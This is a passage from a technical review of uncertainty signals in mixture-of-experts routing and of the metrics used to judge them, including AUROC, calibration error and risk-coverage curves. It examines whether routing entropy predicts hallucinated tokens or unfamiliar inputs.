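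The projected cost is the sum of each mechanism's average weight multiplied by its cost. All three mechanisms ran for every token, which costs 1.45 times as much as full attention alone on Ferrari's figures, so the projected cost isn't a measured saving. It does show that the prior had a strong effect. A projected cost of 59.3% implies an average weight between 42% and 52% on full attention, whereas 25.1% implies at most 12%. Using the prior's average weights for every token would have given a projected cost of 22.3%.

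Despite that similarity, the entropy figures suggest that the router learned to be more decisive than its prior. Percentages only make sense for an entropy with a fixed range, so these are presumably Shannon entropies of the mixture weights, divided by the maximum of log 3. On that reading, the prior's average weights have an entropy of 66%, while the trained router's entropy is 43.3%, about that of an 82–18 split between two mechanisms.

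The averages don't establish Ferrari's conclusion that the prior prevents routing collapse, in which a router sends nearly everything to the same component. A router that gave every character the same 82–18 split would have the same low entropy, but it would have effectively collapsed because it would treat every character alike. Ferrari mentions preliminary signs that routing varies between tokens, with more full attention around named entities and quotation marks and more local attention in repetitive text, but gives no figures. The 64-character sequences also leave little room to test the main advantage of full attention, which is access to distant text.

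Ferrari reports no values of U for the trained model and doesn't compare U with the model's errors. The paper lists calibration error among the measurements planned for the next phase, yet its conclusion describes the uncertainty estimates as calibrated. The experiment supports the claim that a prior can steer a router towards attention that uses less compute, with a small loss in accuracy, but it provides no evidence about whether U is useful as a warning.

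### Separating selection from sharing

In Ferrari's Dirichlet, one set of parameters determines both which mechanisms matter for a token and how the weight is divided among them. *DirMoE* (ICLR 2026) separates these two decisions in a mixture-of-experts layer.

Its router computes a score for each expert, adds random noise, and passes the result through a sigmoid to get a number between 0 and 1 that acts as a switch. A temperature setting that falls during training moves the switches closer to fully on or fully off. The router then builds a Dirichlet with a high concentration parameter for each expert that is on and a low one for each expert that is off. It draws a vector of shares from this Dirichlet, multiplies each expert's share by its switch, and rescales the products to sum to 1.

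The designer can choose how much weight the active experts should have on average. With E experts, k of them active, and a target share m, the ratio of the high parameter to the low one has to be

m/(1 − m) × (E − k)/k

For one active expert out of eight and a target of 90%, the ratio is 63.

The training loss adds the KL term to three others: the language-modelling loss, a penalty when the number of active experts differs from k, and a reconstruction term, for which a small decoder reconstructs the token's vector from the routing weights alone. Because the router draws its weights at random during training, the concentration parameters affect both the language-modelling loss and the reconstruction. The data therefore have some influence on the spread, which they lack in Ferrari's listing. However, *DirMoE* fixes the overall scale of the posterior in advance, using a formula that targets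 a chosen level of sparsity, so the posterior's entropy partly reflects the designer's setting.

Differential entropy would be a particularly poor summary of this router. If the active expert in the example has a parameter of 1, the seven inactive experts have parameters of about 0.016 and contribute nearly all of the differential entropy, which is about −406.

*DirMoE* doesn't use the entropy as a warning signal or test whether the router's spread is larger on tokens that the model gets wrong. In its experiments, a model with 185 million parameters, trained on about 30 billion tokens, averaged 41.1% on seven standard benchmarks, compared with 40.0% for the best of six other routing methods. Each training step took about 1% longer than with an ordinary router, and experts specialised more by subject. The paper often uses the word "calibration", by which it means setting the active experts'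 expected share to a target value.

### A Dirichlet over answers, built up by routing

Huang's networks also combine routing with a Dirichlet, but their Dirichlet is over the possible answers. A shared network turns the input into one feature vector. At each step, a router picks a single expert, which uses the features to add evidence for each class to a running total. The network can stop and answer once the Dirichlet's differential entropy falls below a threshold.

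Because the training data include the correct class, the loss affects the total concentration in a way that it can't in Ferrari's listing. Its first term is minus the log of the correct class's average probability, which depends only on the ratios between the parameters. But no parameter can be less than 1, so a confident prediction needs a large total concentration. With ten classes, for example, giving one of them a probability of 0.999 requires a total of at least 9,000, because the other nine parameters sum to at least 9.

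The second term penalises high differential entropy at every step, whether or not the prediction is right. On CIFAR-10, the first term had fallen to 0.001–0.002 by the 100th pass through the training data, and the entropy term dominated the rest of training. The average total concentration rose from 10 to more than 6,000. Some of that confidence reflects the labels, and some comes from the entropy penalty itself. For a later navigation task, Huang replaced this term with one that penalised evidence only for incorrect actions.

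Huang tested calibration with expected calibration error, which is the average gap between a model's stated confidence and its accuracy. Lower is better.

| Task | Huang's network | Comparison models |
|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 images | 0.015 | 0.026 (ordinary network), 0.027 (mixture of experts) |
| Diagnosis from symptoms | 0.166; 0.259 when stopping early | 0.016 (ordinary network), 0.031 (decision trees) |
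| Next word in an artificial language | 0.022; 0.051 when stopping early | 0.011 (transformer), 0.008 (mixture of experts) |

The network was better calibrated than the ordinary network on images but much worse calibrated on diagnosis, where the two were equally accurate. Huang attributes the overconfidence to evidence that can only accumulate, combined with a dataset in which symptoms predict diseases very reliably. These figures evaluate the average class probabilities, not the differential entropy.

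Huang tested the entropy itself less directly. It was generally higher for photographs of house numbers, which the network had never seen, than for CIFAR-10 images, though Huang shows this with histograms and reports no AUROC. The network could stop after the first expert for nearly 90% of CIFAR-10 images with no loss of accuracy. Huang takes this as a sign that entropy identifies the easy images, but the same result would appear if the first expert's answers were as accurate as the final ones for every image. In the diagnosis task, the network stopped early for every patient and accuracy didn't change, so the threshold wasn't separating easy cases from hard ones.

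Huang's networks can also abstain when the total concentration is too low. This rule worked every time an unfamiliar hazard appeared in the navigation task, but it never triggered in the language task. Huang argues that a prompt containing an unknown word produces no evidence, but the reported output contradicts this. With no evidence, each of the 65 vocabulary words would have had a probability of 1.5%, but the network gave its top word 5.7%.

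### Gaussian scores and learned temperatures

A router can also represent uncertainty without a Dirichlet. Ferrari cites Li and Wicker's results as the empirical motivation for Bayesian routing, but both versions of their method, VMoER, work with the router's scores before softmax converts them into weights.

The first places a Gaussian distribution over the scores. It keeps the original router and adds a small network that outputs a correction to each score and a covariance matrix, which describes how much the scores vary and which ones vary together. The prior is a Gaussian centred on the original scores, with a variance of 1 for each and no correlation. The KL term is then

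½ (tr Σ + ‖Δμ‖² − N − log |Σ|)

where Δμ is the vector of corrections, Σ is the covariance matrix and N is the number of experts. It is zero when the corrections are zero and Σ matches the prior. During training, the router draws one set of scores for each token. At evaluation, it draws 35, averages the resulting weights, and selects the top experts from the average. The uncertainty score is tr Σ, the sum of the variances.

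The prior here keeps the router close to decisions that already worked in a trained model, whereas Ferrari's favours components that need less compute. If two experts have similar skills, a token that suits one probably suits the other, so their scores should rise and fall together. The Gaussian can represent this pattern, but a Dirichlet can't, because it makes any two weights negatively correlated. Their covariance is −mᵢmⱼ/(α₀ + 1), where mᵢ and mⱼ are the mean weights and the overall concentration α₀ is the only other free parameter.

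Li and Wicker sample the scores during training, so the task loss can influence all of the covariance matrix except the variance of a shift common to all the scores. Softmax cancels that shift, so only the KL term affects its variance. The scale of the rest of the matrix still depends on the KL term's coefficient, which they chose separately for each dataset, typically 0.01 or 0.1. They first fine-tuned each model as usual, then froze it and trained only the new networks, in the ten layers where small disturbances to the input changed the choice of experts most.

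The second version learns a temperature for each token. The router divides its scores by this temperature before applying softmax, then samples experts from the resulting probabilities. Scores of 2, 1 and 0 give probabilities of 0.67, 0.24 and 0.09 at a temperature of 1, and 0.51, 0.31 and 0.19 at a temperature of 2. A loss term equal to minus the log of the temperature encourages higher temperatures, while the task loss lowers the temperature where random choices hurt the prediction. Li and Wicker report that the temperature can collapse during training unless it starts from a carefully chosen value.

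This version produces a single set of probabilities per token, not a distribution over possible sets, so it has no counterpart to the mutual information of a Dirichlet. Either the temperature itself or the Shannon entropy of the rescaled probabilities can serve as an uncertainty score. Li and Wicker, unlike Ferrari, tested their scores directly by checking whether the scores distinguished familiar exam questions from unfamiliar ones.

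## What it means for an uncertainty signal to track errors

Researchers test uncertainty signals in at least four ways: whether they rank errors as more uncertain than correct outputs, whether their values match observed error rates, how much the error rate falls when a system rejects uncertain cases, and whether they detect unfamiliar inputs. A signal can pass one of these tests and fail another. For example, it may separate unfamiliar questions from familiar ones but fail to separate wrong answers from right ones. *Where Is Uncertainty Observed?* (Liang, Ceccatelli and colleagues, 2026) surveyed 146 papers that evaluate uncertainty against correctness and found that 81 reported only ranking.

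### Ranking errors above correct tokens

For error detection, AUROC is the chance that a randomly picked wrong token has a higher uncertainty score than a randomly picked correct one. The number of errors that a signal with a given AUROC would catch also depends on the error rate, the number of tokens the system can defer, and the shapes of the score distributions for wrong and correct tokens.

Suppose a model produces 1,000 tokens, 50 of them wrong, and a system passes the 100 most uncertain to a stronger model. Suppose also that the scores of correct and wrong tokens follow normal distributions with the same standard deviation, and that their means are d standard deviations apart. Then

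AUROC = Φ(d/√2)

where Φ is the cumulative distribution function of the standard normal. An AUROC of 0.75 gives d = 0.95, and an AUROC of 0.574 gives d = 0.26. The threshold t that defers exactly 100 tokens solves

950 × (1 − Φ(t)) + 50 × (1 − Φ(t − d)) = 100

and the second term on the left is the number of errors caught.

| Signal | Errors caught | Correct tokens deferred | Errors accepted |
|---|---|---|---|
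| Random choice | 5 | 95 | 45 |
| AUROC 0.574 | 7.5 | 92.5 | 42.5 |
| AUROC 0.75 | 17 | 83 | 33 |
| Perfect ranking | 50 | 50 | 0 |

A signal with an AUROC of 0.75 catches more than three times as many errors as random choice, but it still misses two thirds of the errors. Fonseca and colleagues measured an AUROC of 0.574 for router entropy on one model. A signal with that AUROC catches only two or three more errors than the five that random choice would catch.

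These counts depend heavily on the normal assumption. If every wrong token scored higher than 75% of the correct tokens, the AUROC would still be 0.75, but about 237 correct tokens would rank above all the errors and the system would catch none. If three quarters of the errors scored above every correct token and the rest scored below all of them, the AUROC would be the same, but the system would catch 37 or 38. Anyone planning to defer a fixed share of tokens should therefore directly measure how many errors the system catches at that share.

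### Calibration

A signal is calibrated if its stated probabilities match observed frequencies, so that 10% of the tokens given a 10% chance of being wrong are wrong. To compute expected calibration error, the measure Huang used, Hoarau (2026), in *Can We Trust Our Models?*, sorts predictions into bins according to their stated probability and averages the gaps:

ECE = Σₘ (nₘ/N) × |fₘ − pₘ|

Here nₘ is the number of cases in bin m, N is the total, fₘ is the observed frequency and pₘ is the average stated probability.

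Calibration and ranking are independent. Suppose 50 of the 1,000 tokens are wrong. If a signal gives every token a 5% chance of being wrong, its calibration error is zero, but its AUROC is 0.5 because all the scores are the same. A signal that gives wrong tokens a probability of 0.6 and correct tokens 0.5 has a perfect AUROC, but its calibration error is 0.495 if the two values fall in separate bins. *Performance evaluation of predictive AI models to support medical decisions* (2024) notes that AUROC depends only on the order of the scores, so order-preserving transformations leave it unchanged.

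A raw entropy can't be well or badly calibrated, because it isn't a probability. Dividing it by its maximum doesn't make it one, so Ferrari's average routing entropy of 43.3% doesn't imply that 43.3% of the tokens are wrong. To get a probability, one has to collect tokens known to be right or wrong and fit a map from entropy to error rate, for example with logistic regression. Calibration then describes the entropy and the map together, and it can fail on new data even when the entropy still ranks tokens just as well. For example, the error rate might rise from 5% when the map is fitted to 20% in use, while the distributions of scores among wrong and correct tokens stay the same. A token with a stated risk of 10% would then have an actual risk of about 35%, but the AUROC wouldn't change.

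Thresholds can fail in the same way. Fonseca and colleagues trained several classifiers to combine a model's internal signals into one error score per token. On Gemma-4-26B, XGBoost, a method based on decision trees, had the highest AUROC, averaging 0.753 over five datasets. But its average F1 score, which combines the share of errors caught with the share of alarms that were right, was only 0.276. Logistic regression had a slightly lower AUROC, 0.725, but an F1 of 0.693. The XGBoost threshold worked on new questions from the source of the training data, with an F1 of 0.782, but F1 fell below 0.18 on each of the other four datasets.

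Hoarau calls a two-class model epistemically calibrated if, among inputs that receive the same distribution over probabilities, the observed frequency of the positive class equals the distribution's mean. In such a model, the distribution's spread gives no information about the label beyond what the mean gives. Differential entropy or mutual information can therefore improve error detection only where the mean is miscalibrated. The theorem applies to distributions over label probabilities, not to a Dirichlet over mixture weights, whose mean isn't a prediction of the next token.

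### Coverage and risk

In selective prediction, a model answers only when its confidence is high enough. Coverage is the share of cases it answers, and selective risk is the error rate among those cases. Deferring the 100 most uncertain of the 1,000 tokens gives 90% coverage. Under the normal assumption, doing this with a signal whose AUROC is 0.75 lowers the selective risk from 5% to 3.65%.

*Concurrent Criterion Validation of a Validity Screen for LLM Confidence Signals* (2026) reports such figures for 20 language models on 524 test items each. Anthropic's Sonnet 4.6 answered 92.7% of the items correctly, and its confidence ratings had an AUROC of 0.717. Keeping only the most confident 80% of its answers cut the error rate from 7.3% to 3.4%. Keeping only the most confident 50% cut it only to 2.3%.

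Plotting risk against coverage for every threshold gives a risk-coverage curve, which researchers often summarise by the area under it (AURC). For a finite dataset, *Aligning Language Models with Selective Prediction* (2026) calculates the AURC by ranking the cases by confidence, computing the error rate among the top one, the top two and so on, and averaging the results. This gives great weight to errors near the top. With 1,000 cases, an error in first place adds almost eleven times as much to the AURC as an error in 500th place.

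Traub, Bungert and colleagues (2024), in *Overcoming Common Flaws in the Evaluation of Selective Classification Systems*, show that this can reverse a comparison. On CIFAR-10, AURC preferred one method to another that had both higher accuracy and a better ranking of its errors. A few confident failures, on images that were ambiguous or had the wrong label, outweighed the rest of the 446 errors. Their alternative, AUGRC, counts accepted errors as a share of all cases, not only of accepted ones, before averaging over coverage. For outputs that are simply right or wrong, it depends only on AUROC and the accuracy a:

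AUGRC = (1 − AUROC) × a(1 − a) + ½(1 − a)²

For the 1,000 tokens, this gives an average of 13 accepted errors at an AUROC of 0.75, 21 at 0.574 and 25 for random choice. These figures don't depend on normally distributed scores, but they average over every possible coverage, including levels nobody would use, so they are better for comparing methods than for predicting how a particular system will perform.

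### Detecting unfamiliar inputs

Suppose 100 of the 1,000 tokens come from an unfamiliar subject, and a signal ranks all of them above the other 900. Its AUROC for unfamiliarity is 1. If 5% of the tokens in each group are wrong, deferring those 100 catches five of the 50 errors, no better than chance. If 20% of the unfamiliar tokens are wrong and the total is still 50 errors, deferring them catches 20, but the AUROC for errors is only 0.66 when the ranking within each group is random. Detecting unfamiliar text helps find errors only to the extent that errors are concentrated there.

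### What counts as an error for one token

All of these tests except the last require someone to decide which tokens are wrong. One approach compares the model's prediction with a reference text and counts a token as an error if the model gave the actual next token a low probability. This is cheap, because any text can serve as the reference, but it mixes mistakes with legitimate variety. If q is the true distribution of continuations and p is the model's, the average loss at a position is

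H(q) + KL(q ‖ p)

The first term would remain even if the model were perfect, and the second measures how far the model's probabilities are from the true ones. If the probabilities given earlier for "So long and thanks for" were the true ones, even a perfect model's top word would differ from the reference 56% of the time. A perfect model's entropy equals its average loss at every position, so entropy could predict loss very well even in a model that could not be improved. The definition also doesn't account for falsehoods in the reference. A model that gave "Sydney" a probability of 0.95 as Australia's capital would have a loss of only 0.05 nats on a text with the same mistake.

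Fonseca and colleagues count a token as an error if it overlaps a span that their judge, the language model GLM-5.1, marked as false or unsupported. This definition is closer to what a reader cares about. In one answer, the model OLMoE named the director of *Barbie* as Liesl Tommy instead of Greta Gerwig. Both the first and last names are wrong, but "Tommy" may be easy to predict after "Liesl", so even a good uncertainty signal could be low on "Tommy".

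Their examples also show that an unsupported answer can be true. Gemma correctly answered "Greta Gerwig" when asked who had won a Director of the Year award, but the judge marked the answer as a hallucination, apparently because the evidence referred to her only as "the Barbie director".

A third definition counts a token as an error if it causes a later answer to be wrong. To test this, one could generate many continuations with the token and many with an alternative, then compare how often each set reaches the right answer. If the success rate is 30% with the chosen token and 80% with the alternative, the token made a wrong answer much more likely, even if it looks harmless on its own. By this definition, "Tommy" may not be an error, since the answer was already wrong after "Liesl". The test takes a lot of compute, since 20 continuations for each of two options at 1,000 positions would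 require 40,000 generations.

### From tokens to answers

Many benchmarks label only whole answers, so researchers have to combine the token scores, usually by taking the average or the maximum. Suppose one ten-token answer has an entropy of 3 nats at one token and 0.1 at the others, while a second has 0.8 throughout. The first answer has a higher maximum (3 vs. 0.8) but a lower average (0.39 vs. 0.8). If the spike falls on a false date and the second answer is correct, the maximum ranks the answers correctly. If the spike falls on a harmless opening word and the second answer is wrong, the average ranks them correctly. Whether a method whose scores spike at isolated errors outperforms another can therefore depend on how the scores are combined.

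Fonseca and colleagues found that the ranking of two scores on OLMoE reversed sharply between individual tokens and whole answers. For individual tokens, the entropy of the next-token distribution had an AUROC of 0.639, and a score based on attention weights had 0.303. For whole answers, using whichever way of combining token scores worked better for each method, entropy had 0.381 and the attention score had 0.748. Some of these averages rest on very little data. The judge accepted only 19 of OLMoE's 400 answers on each of two datasets, so each accepted answer determined about 5% of the AUROC for its dataset.

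The maximum also tends to rise with length. If each correct token has an independent 1% chance of exceeding a threshold, a correct answer triggers a false alarm about 10% of the time if it has ten tokens and about 63% of the time if it has 100.

### Length bias and unreliable judges

Length becomes a serious problem when it affects the labels too. *Revisiting Uncertainty Quantification Evaluation in Language Models* (Santilli, Goliński et al., 2025) shows that anything that affects both the uncertainty score and the errors in the labels systematically distorts AUROC. For example, the probability of a whole answer falls with every added token, so long answers look uncertain. ROUGE-L, a common measure of word overlap with a reference answer, also tends to give long answers low marks, even when they are right. The uncertainty score then appears to detect errors partly because both the score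 and the labels depend on length.

The effect can be large. In *The Illusion of Progress* (2025), perplexity had an AUROC of 0.852 for Mistral-7B's answers on one dataset with labels from ROUGE-L, and 0.584 with labels from a language model. The paper reports this as a 45.9% fall, which is relative to the lower figure; relative to the higher one, the fall is 31%. The bias doesn't always inflate scores, and for Llama-3.1-8B several were slightly higher with the language model's labels.

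The evidence conflicts on whether answer length is still useful once the correctness labels improve. Santilli and colleagues found that length ranked last among the methods when language models judged correctness. In *The Illusion of Progress*, the average length of several sampled answers still had an AUROC of 0.713 for Mistral-7B, close to the 0.732 of semantic entropy, which measures how much sampled answers differ in meaning. Wrong answers were longer in those tests, so length may carry some information on particular models and datasets, and a new signal should at least outperform it.

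Both papers recommend language models as judges because they agreed with people better than word overlap did, but these judges still make many mistakes. On 200 answers that *The Illusion of Progress* selected to include many disagreements between the judge and ROUGE-L, human annotators found that 26% of the answers the judge marked wrong were right, compared with 60% of those ROUGE-L marked wrong. Fonseca and colleagues found that their judge disagreed with one human annotator on 27 of 200 answers, again in a sample chosen to include difficult cases. They checked labels for whole answers, not the boundaries of the false spans. *The Labeling Problem in Hallucination Detection Benchmarks* (2026) found that some automatic labellers mark too many hallucinations while others miss them, and that changing a judge's prompt can shift the balance between these errors.

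When wrong tokens are rare, labelling mistakes can distort the measured AUROC even if they are unrelated to the uncertainty score. If 50 of 1,000 tokens are wrong, a judge that catches 90% of them and falsely flags 5% of the correct ones marks about 92 tokens as wrong, and more than half of those are correct. A signal with a true AUROC of 0.75 would then score 0.62. Such mistakes make every signal look weaker without favouring one, but Santilli and colleagues warn that a judge can favour a method that relies on the same language model. A similar risk arises when the same judge labels a classifier's training data and grades its output, as in Fonseca and colleagues' tests, because the classifier may have learned to reproduce the judge's labelling mistakes as well as to detect real errors.

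Their data contain another possible shortcut. The models answered each training question once with supporting evidence and once without it. For Gemma, the judge marked 85.4% of the answers without evidence as hallucinated, but only 13.3% of those with it. On these answers, a score based only on whether the prompt included evidence would have an AUROC of 0.86. Reporting results separately for the two conditions would show how much a detector adds beyond that score.

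### Comparing models of different accuracy

AUROC doesn't change when errors become more or less common if the score distributions stay the same. *The Calls are Coming from Inside the Model* (2026) gives this as a reason to trust AUROC for comparing models with different error rates. But *Pitfalls of In-Domain Uncertainty Estimation and Ensembling in Deep Learning* (2020) rejects such comparisons for error detection, because each model makes different mistakes and the detection problem therefore differs between models. It accepts many comparisons on unfamiliar inputs, where the labels are the same for every model.

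AUROC can fall when a model improves. Suppose 30 of a model's 50 errors are easy to detect, with an AUROC of 0.9 against the correct tokens, and the other 20 are hard, with an AUROC of 0.55. The overall AUROC is 0.76. If further training fixes the 30 easy errors and changes nothing else, the AUROC falls to about 0.55. AUGRC does reflect the improvement in this case, because the average number of accepted errors per 1,000 tokens falls from 12.7 to 9.0.

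Some evidence suggests that inaccurate models don't generally get higher AUROC. Across 523 image classifiers, *What Can We Learn From The Selective Prediction And Uncertainty Estimation Performance* (2023) found a rank correlation of 0.03 between AUROC and accuracy, and the classifier with the highest AUROC had the fourth-highest accuracy. The lack of an overall trend doesn't make the AUROCs of two particular models comparable, so evaluations of a router that changes both a model's accuracy and its uncertainty need to report accuracy alongside AUROC.

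## Whether uncertainty in routing or mixture weights predicts wrong outputs

In the most direct test of routing entropy as an error signal, it detected false tokens with an AUROC of 0.574 in one language model and 0.446 in another. Routers with learned uncertainty have produced higher numbers, but those tests measured calibration or the detection of unfamiliar questions. The evidence on Dirichlet entropy is indirect, because none of these routers places a Dirichlet over its mixture weights and Ferrari reports no comparison between U and the attention router's mistakes.

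### Routing entropy and false tokens

Fonseca and colleagues tested OLMoE, which selects 8 of 64 experts in each of its 16 layers, and Gemma-4-26B, which selects 8 of 128 in each of its 30 layers, plus one expert that always runs. The models answered 365 news questions from the first half of 2026 and 200 questions from each of four other datasets. GLM-5.1 then marked the false or unsupported spans in their answers.

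For each generated token, the researchers computed the Shannon entropy of the router's weights over all experts in a layer. This is ordinary routing entropy, not the entropy of a Dirichlet distribution.

They also recorded other internal signals, such as how many experts the model had effectively used up to that point in the answer. They then trained classifiers, called InnerExpert, to combine these signals with measures of the model's attention and hidden states. They trained them on the two models' answers to 2,318 news questions from 2024 and 2025. The table gives average AUROCs over the five test datasets.

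| Signal | OLMoE, tokens | Gemma, tokens | OLMoE, answers | Gemma, answers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Routing entropy | 0.574 | 0.446 | 0.565 | 0.327 |
| Effective number of experts used so far | 0.675 | 0.602 | 0.685 | 0.784 |
| Entropy of the next-token distribution | 0.639 | 0.541 | 0.381 | 0.604 |
| XGBoost classifier on the combined signals | 0.736 | 0.753 | 0.882 | 0.912 |

For individual tokens, routing entropy predicted errors less well than next-token entropy in both models. In the earlier example of deferring 100 of 1,000 tokens, choosing them by next-token entropy would catch about 10 of the 50 errors in OLMoE, while choosing them by routing entropy would catch 7 or 8. In Gemma, choosing by routing entropy would catch only 3 or 4, fewer than the 5 expected from choosing at random.

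An AUROC below 0.5 is still informative, because the signal can be reversed. Treating Gemma's tokens with low routing entropy as the suspicious ones would give an AUROC of 0.554, slightly above the 0.541 of next-token entropy. But the useful direction differs between the two models, and choosing it requires labelled errors from the model in question. A general rule to defer tokens with high routing entropy would have helped a little on OLMoE and made results worse on Gemma.

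Disagreement among the selected experts did not predict errors much better. The similarity of their output vectors had token-level AUROCs of 0.442 and 0.437 in the two models. If higher similarity counted as a higher score, dissimilarity was a weak sign of error in both, with an AUROC of about 0.56.

The classifier's much better results don't show that routing entropy adds value when combined with other signals. The classifier receives 1,360 numbers for each OLMoE token, and only 16 are routing entropies, one per layer. Most of the others measure how much the model has used each expert. Fonseca and colleagues compare single signals with the full classifier, which doesn't show how much worse the classifier would perform without the routing signals. One of their comparison methods, HaluNet, uses token probabilities, output entropy and hidden states but nothing from the router. On whole answers,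 its AUROCs were 0.851 for OLMoE and 0.901 for Gemma, not far below XGBoost's 0.882 and 0.912.

The effective number of experts looks more promising, but it may partly reflect answer length. A layer's record of expert use can cover at most eight experts after one token and sixteen after two, so the number tends to rise as an answer gets longer. In the published examples, Gemma's correct answers are often as short as "19%" or "Queen Mary 2", while many of its made-up answers are one or two sentences long. The baselines don't include answer length, although it would be easy to add.

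Calculating the entropy of the router's weights takes almost no extra computation, because the router computes those weights anyway. Collecting all of the routing and expert signals, by contrast, made generation take about 2.5 times as long, and running the classifier as well made it take about three times as long.

### Detecting unfamiliar questions

Li and Wicker tested whether a router's uncertainty could separate familiar exam questions from unfamiliar ones. They fine-tuned Granite, a mixture-of-experts model with about 3 billion parameters, on OpenBookQA, which contains multiple-choice questions on elementary science. They then mixed in questions from two other school-science sets, ARC-Easy and ARC-Challenge, and from exams in medicine and law. For each question, they averaged the uncertainty at the last token, where the model predicts the letter of its answer, over the ten layers with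 modified routers.

| Signal | ARC-Easy | ARC-Challenge | Medicine | Law | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Routing entropy, ordinary router | 0.612 | 0.633 | 0.679 | 0.683 | 0.652 |
| Routing entropy, Gaussian router | 0.615 | 0.652 | 0.692 | 0.677 | 0.659 |
| Variance of the scores, Gaussian router | 0.609 | 0.709 | 0.844 | 0.834 | 0.749 |
| Routing entropy after learned temperature | 0.621 | 0.693 | 0.834 | 0.824 | 0.743 |
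| Learned temperature alone | 0.502 | 0.498 | 0.512 | 0.523 | 0.509 |

The improvement is large for medicine and law, moderate for ARC-Challenge and absent for ARC-Easy. Two other models, Qwen and DeepSeek, had a similar pattern. Replacing ordinary routing entropy with score variance raised the average from 0.677 to 0.773 for Qwen and from 0.637 to 0.733 for DeepSeek. The choice of layers also mattered. On law questions, the variance had an AUROC of 0.834 when Li and Wicker modified the ten layers most sensitive to noise, but only 0.698 when they modified the first ten.

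The second and third rows are the most relevant to Dirichlet routers, because they come from the same trained router. The entropy of its average weights was hardly better than an ordinary router's, while the variance of its scores was much better. A distribution over routing decisions can therefore carry information that the average weights don't. The closest equivalent to this variance in a Dirichlet router is the total concentration, but it might behave differently, because the task loss influences the variance in the Gaussian router but, in Ferrari's code listing, has no direct influence on the total concentration once the average weights are fixed.

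In the last two rows, dividing the scores by the temperature seems to improve the entropy a great deal, even though the temperature itself carries almost no information. Li and Wicker attribute the improvement to an interaction between the temperature and the scores. Even a temperature that is the same for every token can change which tokens have the highest entropy. Suppose four experts' scores are 3, 0, 0 and 0 for one token and 5, 5, 0 and 0 for another. At a temperature of 1, the entropies are 0.53 and 0.73 nats, so the second token is more uncertain. At a temperature of 3, they are 1.27 and 1.13 nats, so the first token is more uncertain.

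Li's earlier thesis casts some doubt on this row. It reports an AUROC of only 0.683 on medical questions for the entropy of the learned-temperature router, compared with 0.834 in the later paper, although the two works report the same figures for the Gaussian router. The later paper specifies that it computes the entropy after dividing by the temperature, which may explain the difference. According to Li, the temperature was uninformative because the task loss dominated training, so the network learned to ignore the term that encouraged higher temperatures.

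The more important comparison in the thesis is with the entropy of the model's next-token distribution. On medical questions, this output entropy had an AUROC of 0.762 in the unmodified model, compared with 0.679 for routing entropy. In the model with the Gaussian router, it reached 0.853, compared with 0.844 for the variance of the router's scores. Output entropy also scored higher on the other three datasets, but never by more than 0.01.

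Li and Wicker conclude that the router's variance is a better signal of unfamiliar data than standard predictive entropy, but their tables compare it with the entropy of the router's weights. On the thesis's figures, the output distribution detects unfamiliar questions as well as the router's variance does. The Gaussian router did raise the output distribution's average AUROC over the four datasets from 0.71 to 0.76.

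### From unfamiliar questions to wrong answers

Neither work tests whether the router's signals separate right answers from wrong ones. The unfamiliarity scores would help more with that if the model made most of its mistakes on unfamiliar inputs.

Suppose a signal detects unfamiliar questions with an AUROC of A, but within each dataset its scores have nothing to do with correctness. If a share e of the wrong answers and a share c of the right answers are to unfamiliar questions, its AUROC for errors is

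½ + (A − ½)(e − c)

Li and Wicker's accuracy figures give plausible values. When they trained and tested Granite with the Gaussian router on one dataset at a time, it correctly answered 74.0% of the OpenBookQA questions, 49.4% of the medical questions and 88.0% of the ARC-Challenge questions. This illustration assumes that these accuracies also hold for the model trained only on OpenBookQA, and that each test contains equal numbers of familiar and unfamiliar questions.

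When the unfamiliar questions are medical, they account for 66% of the wrong answers and 40% of the right ones. The variance therefore has an AUROC of only 0.59 for detecting errors, although it has 0.844 for detecting unfamiliar questions. Even perfect detection of medical questions would give only 0.63 for errors. When the unfamiliar questions come from ARC-Challenge, they are easier than the familiar ones and account for 32% of the wrong answers and 54% of the right ones. The variance then has an AUROC of 0.709 for unfamiliar questions but 0.45 for errors, which is worse than chance.

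The actual accuracies after training on OpenBookQA alone could be quite different, and the variance might also help separate wrong answers from right ones within a dataset. But the calculation shows that the same detector could help with one kind of unfamiliar question and mislead with another.

Li and Wicker's calibration results are impressive, but they don't establish whether routing uncertainty predicts wrong outputs. On OpenBookQA, the Gaussian router reduced Granite's expected calibration error from 0.252 to 0.015, while accuracy fell from 74.6% to 74.0%. These figures describe the model's answer probabilities and are computed without using the variance of the router's scores. Good calibration also doesn't guarantee that confidence is useful for ranking correct answers above wrong ones.

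The average loss, which fell from 1.38 to 0.65 nats, is more informative. A model with 74.0% accuracy would have a loss of 0.86 if it always gave its chosen answer a probability of 0.74 and divided the rest equally among the other three options. The lower loss of 0.65 suggests that the model's answer probabilities vary usefully between questions. They may have done so before the change too, since an overconfident model can have a high loss even if it ranks its answers well. The lower loss is evidence for using the answer probabilities, rather than the router's variance, to find errors.

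Better calibration can come with more mistakes. On medical questions, the Gaussian router reduced calibration error from 0.183 to 0.022, but accuracy fell from 55.0% to 49.4%.

A third reported benefit is more stable expert selection. Li and Wicker added a little noise to the inputs of Granite's routers and compared the selected experts before and after. They measured overlap as the number of experts in both selections divided by the number in either. At a moderate noise level, the overlap was 0.650 with the ordinary router and 0.886 with the Gaussian one. This stability may make the model more robust, but it doesn't show that the answers are right, since a router that always chose the same experts would have an overlap of 1 regardless of its errors.

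### When each expert makes its own prediction

In a language model, later layers process each expert's output vector further, so it's hard to say what any one expert "predicts". The relationship between routing and prediction is clearer when each expert is a complete model, as in *Extracting Uncertainty Estimates from Mixtures of Experts for Semantic Segmentation* (Pavlitska, Keskin and colleagues, 2025). The system in that paper labelled every pixel of a traffic scene as road, car, tree and so on. One expert had trained on urban images and the other on highway images, and a small gating network set the weight of each expert's class probabilities.

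If w is the set of gate weights and pₑ is the prediction of expert e, the combined prediction is p̄ = Σₑ wₑpₑ. Its entropy splits into two parts:

H(p̄) = Σₑ wₑH(pₑ) + I

Here I is the mutual information between the choice of expert and the predicted class, which measures how much the experts disagree. It is at most the entropy of the gate weights, H(w), but it can be much smaller.

If the gate gives each of two experts a weight of 0.5, H(w) is 0.69 nats. If both experts give "car" a probability of 0.9 and "road" 0.1, I is zero and the routing doesn't affect the prediction. If one expert reverses those probabilities, I is 0.37 nats. H(w) is the same in both cases, so it can't show whether the experts disagree. When H(w) is near zero, I must be near zero too, and the system repeats the mistakes of whichever expert it relies on.

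Pavlitska and colleagues found that the gate's entropy was almost the same on familiar images as on a set of ambiguous scenes absent from training. They evaluated that entropy only for calibration. The measures they tested against actual errors all use the experts' predictions: the entropy of the combined prediction, mutual information, and the variance of the experts' predictions around the combined one.

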